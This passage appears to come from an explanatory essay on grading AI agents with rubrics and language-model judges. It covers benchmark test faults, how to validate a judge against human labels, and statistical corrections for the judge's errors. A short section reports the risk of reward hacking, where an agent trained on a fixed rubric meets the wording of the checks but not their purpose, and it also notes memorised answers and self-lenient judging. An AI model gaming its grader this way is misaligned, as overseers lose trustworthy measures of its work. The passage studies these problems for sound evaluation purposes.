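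OpenAI found similar faults on a larger scale in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems. It audited 138 that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI, 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, though OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

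In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of data a function accepts. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution with a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

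Such checks can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches than OpenAI did. They reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and would have accepted one for only one problem. METR's sample is small, but most of the difference is probably due to how the problems were selected, because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing. As agents improve, they solve the sound problems, so faulty ones make up a larger share of those they still fail.

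Three experts independently checked every problem before OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, but their review didn't prevent any of this. OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's tasks are broken too. Some of its tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete work passes. Human reviewers named weak tests as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's review with AI agents.

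### Training an agent on a fixed rubric

Gaps in a rubric matter more when an agent learns from it. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose an email gets one point for each of five checks it passes. A kind email that omits the date gets four points and the insulting email above gets five, so training would favour the insulting one.

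An agent trained this way may learn to meet the wording of the checks instead of their purpose. A loop like Anthropic's Outcomes can have a similar effect within a single task, because the agent revises its work until the grader passes it. METR warned in 2025 that optimizing agents for scores that capture only part of what people want could increase "reward hacking", where an agent earns the score without doing what its developers intended.

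A better rubric is one possible remedy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learns from human preferences to write a rubric for each research question. Research agents trained with its rubrics scored higher than agents trained with a general human-written rubric or with rubrics written by GPT-5.

That doesn't show that models write better criteria than experts do. The human rubric was general, while the winning rubrics were tailored to each question. The scores also come from DeepResearch Bench, and Sharma and colleagues point out that a language model wrote that benchmark's rubrics. An agent trained on one model's rubrics may score well on another's without readers noticing any improvement in its reports.

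Sharma and colleagues allowed no model-written criteria in their benchmark for this reason. They also worry that people who review a model's draft stay too close to it. Their experts had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and worked on subjects they knew, but they were not specialists in every topic.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers also choose between precise and vague criteria. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, for the case in front of it. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time somebody applies it. Rules therefore work better when similar cases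 come up often, and standards work better when cases are rare or vary too much to foresee.

The same reasoning gives a rough break-even point for a rubric. If writing the precise checks costs F, applying them costs r per case, and judging a case as a whole costs s, then the checks are cheaper once the number of cases n satisfies

n > F / (s − r).

Suppose the managers need 20 hours to write and try out their checks. A manager takes three minutes to judge an email as a whole, and applying the checks takes the equivalent of half a minute. The checks therefore save 2.5 minutes per email and make up for the initial 20 hours after 1,200 / 2.5 = 480 emails. A company with a thousand complaints a week would reach that number within days, but writing a rubric for one delicate letter to a customer whose data it has lost would be wasteful.

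A language model can apply a vague standard almost as quickly as a precise rule. This makes s and r nearly equal and the break-even point very high, so saving time is no longer much of a reason to write rules. The stronger reason is to control what "professional" means. Customers and managers can also consult a written rule beforehand.

Rules also go wrong in cases that their writers didn't foresee, as the test for "get_annotation" did, and this formula leaves out that drawback. A standard can adapt to such a case if whoever applies it has good judgment.

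### Combining the two

The most developed attempt to mix them is FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of open-source projects turned "fit to merge" into criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, and the others cover qualities such as style and readability. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, and a patch that meets them all gets a weighted total.

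Programs run the tests and check whether the patch changes files it shouldn't, while a language model assesses readability. A precise check replaces opinion particularly well when judging the agent's own tests. A program runs them on the original code, and if they pass there, they can't detect the fault that the agent had to fix. In some complex tasks, a language model also adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, which could have prevented the failures over the name "get_annotation".

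The maintainers also test their own rubrics. They check whether deliberately bad work passes, and then whether a good solution written in an unusual way fails. The company could test its email checks the same way, and the insulting email to Anna would have been a useful first test case.

Some of the blockers are still debatable. In one task, the agent had to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but the patch fails because the warning would split in two if somebody later changed where the function sends its text. A maintainer could reasonably insist that every line go through the function, but someone auditing the benchmark might call this another test that requires an unnecessary detail.

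There is still little evidence that this mixture works. Cognition claims an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but describes it in one place as a lower false-pass rate and in another as fewer false passes and fewer false failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside listing of the benchmark, rates it "Not enough info".

The studies of the separate methods still suggest a way to divide the work. The company can check the payment and the facts in each email precisely, and ask several managers or customers whether they would be happy to send or receive a sample of the emails. When an email passes every check but most of the readers reject it, those readers should write down why. If the same reason keeps coming up, the company can turn it into a new check. If the reason is different each time, the question is better left to the readers.

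## How should a judge be tested and its scores reported?

The company now has precise checks for the facts in each email, and a separate criterion, "The email treats the customer with respect", for what those checks miss. Before it relies on a judge for either kind, it has to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. The test has five steps:

1. Collect outputs that the agent really produced, including enough that fail each criterion.
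2. Have at least two people label every output, without seeing each other's answers or the judge's.
3. Measure how often the people agree, and look into their disagreements.
4. Run the judge on the same outputs and work out its true-pass and true-fail rates for each criterion separately.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the judge's model, its prompt or the wording of a criterion.

Testers should measure how often people agree with each other before they test the judge, so that they can interpret its score. If two support managers agree on only 75% of emails, a judge that agrees with one of them 75% of the time may be doing as well as a third manager would. If the managers agree on 99%, the same judge is clearly making mistakes. Results should also be reported separately for each criterion, because an average of 80% could hide that a judge is right about refunds 99% of the time but about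 tone only 61% of the time.

### Choosing the outputs

Microsoft advises testing a judge on real agent output, because people who invent test cases don't anticipate what agents do. For example, coding agents split one file into three or use a library nobody expected. A support agent might put the arrival date in an email's subject line, and a judge that reads only the body would miss it.

Finding enough failures is harder. If the agent leaves out the date in 5% of its emails, a random sample of 100 contains about five failures, and a judge that always answers yes would be right on the other 95. Anthropic suggests drawing test tasks for agents from the bug tracker and the support queue, which can also supply failures for testing a judge. The company can also use emails from an older version of the agent, or damage good transcripts on purpose, as Mohammadi did with simulated refunds. These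 failures may be easier to spot than the current agent's, so the company should report the judge's results on them separately.

Labelling mainly the outputs that the judge rejected can make a poor judge look good. The judge measured earlier passed 90 of 100 outputs and caught only 8 of the 20 that failed the criterion (40%). If people label all 10 outputs it rejected but only 10 of the 90 it passed, they will find about one of the 12 false passes, and the judge will seem to have caught 8 of 9 failures. The company can compensate by giving nine times the weight to each labelled output that the judge passed, but the result then depends on very few outputs.

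### Why two people should label each output

With only one labeller, the company can't tell that person's mistakes from the judge's. If the labeller is wrong on 5% of criteria and the judge is always right, they will agree on only 95%.

When two labellers disagree, the company should find out why before it chooses a final label. If one of them overlooked something, rereading the email will settle it. If they understood the criterion differently, the company should reword it and have both of them label the email again. If they agree on what the criterion means but still judge the email differently, the company should keep both verdicts, because a third person's tie-breaking vote would hide the disagreement.

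### Why people revise their criteria while grading

Labelling also changes people's minds about what they want. They need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what those criteria are. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after nine practitioners tried a tool for writing and testing criteria.

Suppose a manager is grading an agent's emails against the criterion "The email names a day or date by which the money should arrive", and she passes the first 30. In the 31st, the agent promises the money within an hour, which no bank can do. She decides that the date must also be realistic, and four emails she has already passed now fail. She could hardly have written this rule beforehand, because she hadn't imagined that the agent would make up dates.

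Researchers have since built such revisions into their tests. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models clear up incomplete or contradictory scientific requests before producing a final specification. Before the main labelling, the study's expert labelled five trial cases. Where the expert's labels differed from those the researchers expected, the researchers reworded the rubric and kept their expected labels.

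Microsoft also rewords a criterion when the judge disagrees with a person's verdict, because it believes such disagreements almost always mean the criterion is ambiguous. That seems to underestimate how often judges are wrong, since they also made plenty of mistakes on RuVerBench's carefully filtered criteria. Rewording a criterion after every disagreement may make it fit what the judge can detect instead of what customers need.

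The company therefore needs two sets of emails. It can use the first set to revise the wording, but it should then stop changing the wording and test the judge on the second set. The first set can't serve as the test, because the company kept rewording until the judge got those emails right.

People have to label the agent's work again if the wording of the success criteria changes. If the judge's model or prompt changes, the old labels remain valid and only the judge has to be rerun. Microsoft also retests the judge when the software that runs the agent changes, since this can alter the judge's input. A new agent is another reason to retest, because a judge can make more errors on one agent's work than on another's.

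### What a small sample can prove

Microsoft suggests starting with 5 to 10 outputs whose correct verdicts the developers already know. That is enough to debug the wording, since one surprising verdict can reveal a confusing phrase, but it proves little about accuracy. If a judge gets ten out of ten right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 69% to 100%. The lower limit is the accuracy p at which a perfect result would happen only 2.5% of the time:

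p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.69.

Fifty out of fifty would raise the lower limit to 93%.

The true-fail rate needs more labels, because only failing outputs count towards it. The approximate number is

failing outputs needed = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²,

where p is now the expected true-fail rate. To estimate a rate near 70% to within 10 points, the company needs 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1², or about 80 failing outputs. If one email in five fails the criterion, people have to label about 400 emails to find them. If one in fifty fails, they have to label 4,000. With only 20 failures, as in the example above, the judge's 40% could be anything from about 20% to 60%.

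A sample can also look larger than it is. Five criteria on each of 100 transcripts give 500 verdicts, but a judge that misreads one transcript may get several verdicts wrong. The company should therefore treat the transcript as the unit when calculating the confidence interval. One way is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random sets of whole transcripts from the sample and recalculates the result each time.

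### How three recent papers tested their judges

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) graded phone agents on requests with missing details, such as a booking at the user's "usual restaurant". *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to reward a tool-using agent during training. The table compares their tests with the one in *SCICONVBENCH*.

| | Ning and colleagues | Yue and colleagues | Somasekharan and colleagues |
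|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 transcripts | 100 transcripts | 80 cases |
| Human labellers | Two, each with half of the transcripts | Number not given | One expert |
| Judge's agreement with them | 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) | 89%, 83% and 81% on three qualities | 87.5% and 71.2% on two questions |
| Agreement between people | Not measured | Not given | Not measured |

The *iPrefBench* result is the most convincing, partly because its criteria are clear, such as whether the agent booked the right restaurant for the right number of people. The agreement and kappa together also imply that the sample contained plenty of failures, with roughly 28% of the criteria unmet. Even if every disagreement were a false pass, the judge would still have marked about 85% of the unmet criteria as failed.

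But no two people labelled the same transcript, so the test can't show whether they would have agreed with each other more than 95.7% of the time. Ning and colleagues also regraded the agents' work with a second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which agreed with the first on 95.9% of criteria. The scores depend little on which of the two judges is used, though both could make the same mistakes. The first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the seven agents in the benchmark. The human comparison isn't broken down by agent, so it can't rule out that the judge graded its own work more leniently.

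The judge in *ParaAgent* assessed whether the answer did everything the user asked, whether its claims matched the tool results, and whether those results contained enough evidence. The agreement figures are hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of passes to failures, because a judge that always answered yes might have scored as high.

The agent earned the full reward for its answer only when the judge's verdict was yes on all three questions. The three error rates imply that the judge gave at least one wrong verdict on between 19% and 47% of the transcripts. Yue and colleagues call the reward reliable, which seems too strong, but the reward may still have been useful. On a separate benchmark scored by a program, reinforcement learning raised the agent's tool-calling accuracy from 43.5% to 58.0%, although the judge supplied only part of the reward.

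Somasekharan and colleagues described their procedure in the most detail. They chose 80 cases that included successes and several kinds of failure, and their expert didn't see the judge's scores. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the expert about whether the final specification resolved the problem in 87.5% of cases. It agreed about whether the model had first raised the problem with the user in 71.2% of cases, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 80%.

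One disagreement shows why a second expert would have helped. A user wanted to apply Bernoulli's equation, which assumes no loss of energy, to a hydraulic jump, where flowing water suddenly rises and loses energy. The model pointed out the energy loss and asked how to handle it. The expert counted this as raising the problem, but GPT-5.2, another of the judges tested, did not. GPT-5.2 may have made a mistake, or the rubric may allow both readings, and we can't tell which from one person's label. The expert marked five of the 80 cases as ambiguous under the rubric.

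The researchers acknowledge that their figures compare the judge with a single expert. They also chose the cases partly based on a model's earlier verdicts, so the agreement rates may not apply to the whole benchmark.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Suppose the company's judge has a true-pass rate of 95% and a true-fail rate of 70% on the arrival-date criterion, perhaps because it often accepts "soon" as a date. It then passes 95% of the emails that meet the criterion and 30% of those that don't. If an agent truly names a date in 50% of its emails, its reported pass rate is

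0.95 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 62.5%.

An agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time gets a score of 69%. Both scores are too high, and the real 10-point difference between the agents has shrunk to 6.5 points.

The company can rearrange this calculation to work back from the reported rate to the true one:

true rate = (reported rate + true-fail rate − 1) / (true-pass rate + true-fail rate − 1).

For the second agent, this is (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65, or 60%.

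*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The paper also points out that a raw score can be too low as well as too high. The company's judge overstates true success rates below about 86% and understates higher ones. An agent that truly succeeds 95% of the time would score about 92%.

The corrected rate needs a confidence interval that allows for errors in the judge's measured rates as well as the number of emails it graded. The approximate 95% margin is

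1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + f − 1).

Here p is the reported rate on n emails, t is the corrected rate, f is the true-fail rate measured on m₀ failing emails, and s is the true-pass rate measured on m₁ passing ones. Suppose the judge graded 1,000 emails and was tested on 200 that people had labelled, 80 failing and 120 passing. The margin is then about 8 points, so the company would report 60%, with an interval of 52% to 68%. An ordinary interval around the raw score would run from 66% to 72% and would not contain the true rate.

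Grading 10,000 emails instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin only from 8.4 to 7.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest first labelling a pilot set of about ten outputs of each kind, then adding more of the kind that contributes more uncertainty.

They give an example in which about 200 labels make the interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The example is unusually favourable. The judge passes 30% of outputs and has a true-fail rate of 70%, so the agent's true success rate is estimated at zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. If the same judge passed 70% of outputs, their formula would give an interval about 16 points wide with 200 labels, and the company would need about 540 labels to narrow it to 10 points.

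False passes distort some scores even more, such as pass@k, which Anthropic describes as the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. If an agent fails every attempt because it never names a date, and the judge has an independent 30% chance of passing each failure, the agent would still appear to succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time.

### When the correction fails

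The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new work as on the labelled work. Suppose the company replaces its agent with one that also names a date 60% of the time, but whose failures are harder to spot. The judge's true-fail rate falls from 70% to 50%, and it now passes 77% of the emails. If the company applies the old error rates, the corrected score is 72%. The raw score has risen by 8 points and the corrected score by 12, although the new agent is no better than the old one.

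Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that any mismatch in the judge's error rates is divided by the true-pass rate plus the true-fail rate minus one, so it distorts the corrected score most when the judge is weak. In simulations with a weak judge, a large enough difference between its error rates on two models' work made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

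It also happened with real exam questions. In biology, this sum was 0.09 when Mistral Large judged one model's answers and 0.38 when it judged another's. In one of the biology comparisons, applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that put the wrong model ahead.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and reporting the difference with its interval. If the interval excludes zero, the company shouldn't use the same error rates for both models, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing them is safe. For Mistral Large on mathematics questions, the difference was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.02, so the true difference could be zero or quite large.

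Once each agent has its own labels, the company can use another method, which starts from the human verdicts:

estimated true rate = share people passed in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all other outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample).

The number λ determines how much weight the judge's verdicts get. Suppose people pass 58% of a labelled sample, while the judge passes 67% of that sample and 69% of the other emails. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 59%. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method called PPI++ was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

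Lee and colleagues argue that methods such as PPI++ become biased when the labelled sample has a different mix of good and bad work from the rest. They prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, which can handle a different mix as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The company can therefore use PPI++ if it labelled a random sample of each agent's work, but the Rogan–Gladen correction is a better fit if it added extra failures to the sample.

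Neither method can supply a correct answer for a vague criterion. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a set procedure for resolving their disagreements. Suppose a judge passes 75% of emails as "professional". If support managers' verdicts are the standard, the judge has a true-pass rate of 90% and a true-fail rate of 60%, and the corrected score is 70%. If bank managers' verdicts are the standard, the rates are 95% and 40%, and the corrected score is 43%. Both calculations are right, but each estimates only the share of emails that group of managers would have passed.

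### "Unknown" answers and referral to people

Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. If the company does this, it should also remove the payment record from some test cases and check whether the judge answers "Unknown" on them.

"Unknown" verdicts should be reported separately. If a judge grades 1,000 refunds and gives 900 passes, 40 fails and 60 unknowns, the pass rate is between 90% and 96%, depending on how the unknown cases would turn out. Excluding them gives 95.7%, near the top of that range. Excluding them would also favour an agent that leaves poor records, because more of its failures would be graded as unknown.

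It would be better to send the 60 cases to people, which would take three hours at three minutes each. The company can also refer cases where two judges disagree, or where one judge changes its verdict after the criterion is paraphrased. None of this catches a confident mistake, such as the invented cancellation that Mohammadi's judge passed with 92% stated confidence. People should also check a random sample of the verdicts that nobody referred. The judge's error rates for the correction should come from that sample, because the cases left after referral are probably easier than average.

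Reading transcripts can reveal faults that no agreement figure shows. A reader can see whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the details of the test and read some of the transcripts.

### Reporting a criterion that stays subjective

For subjective outputs, Anthropic recommends structured studies with several trained human raters and treats their consensus as the reference standard. For a criterion such as "The email treats the customer with respect", disagreement among raters is also worth reporting. Suppose five customers read 100 emails. All five answer yes to 68, all five answer no to 7, and they split on the other 25. The company should report all three numbers. It could also let each reader choose both answers if both seem reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues suggest.

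The company can then measure the judge on the 75 unanimous emails. Suppose it passes 66 of the 68 good ones and 1 of the 7 bad ones, so it matches the readers on 72 of 75. Seven bad emails are too few to estimate a true-fail rate, but the result shows that the judge grades most clear cases correctly. For the 25 split emails, the company can report that the judge passed 15, without counting any of the 25 verdicts as right or wrong.

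A program should do the adding up. Microsoft once asked its judge to calculate total scores and got plausible numbers that turned out to be wrong. It now asks the judge only for the separate verdicts and the evidence for them. The company's report on the support agent could look like this:

| Criterion | How the company checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A refund of $42 is recorded in the payment system | A program, on 1,000 cases | 98% pass |
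| The email names a day or date by which the money should arrive | A judge on 1,000 emails, tested on 200 that two people had labelled | Judge passed 69%; corrected estimate 60% (52% to 68%); the two people agreed on 97% of labels |
| The email treats the customer with respect | Five customers and a judge, on 100 emails | All customers yes: 68; split: 25; all no: 7; judge passed 82 |

The report should also give the rubric version, the judge's model and prompt, and the date of the test. If the next report shows 66% for the arrival date, readers can then check whether the company changed the judge or the criterion.
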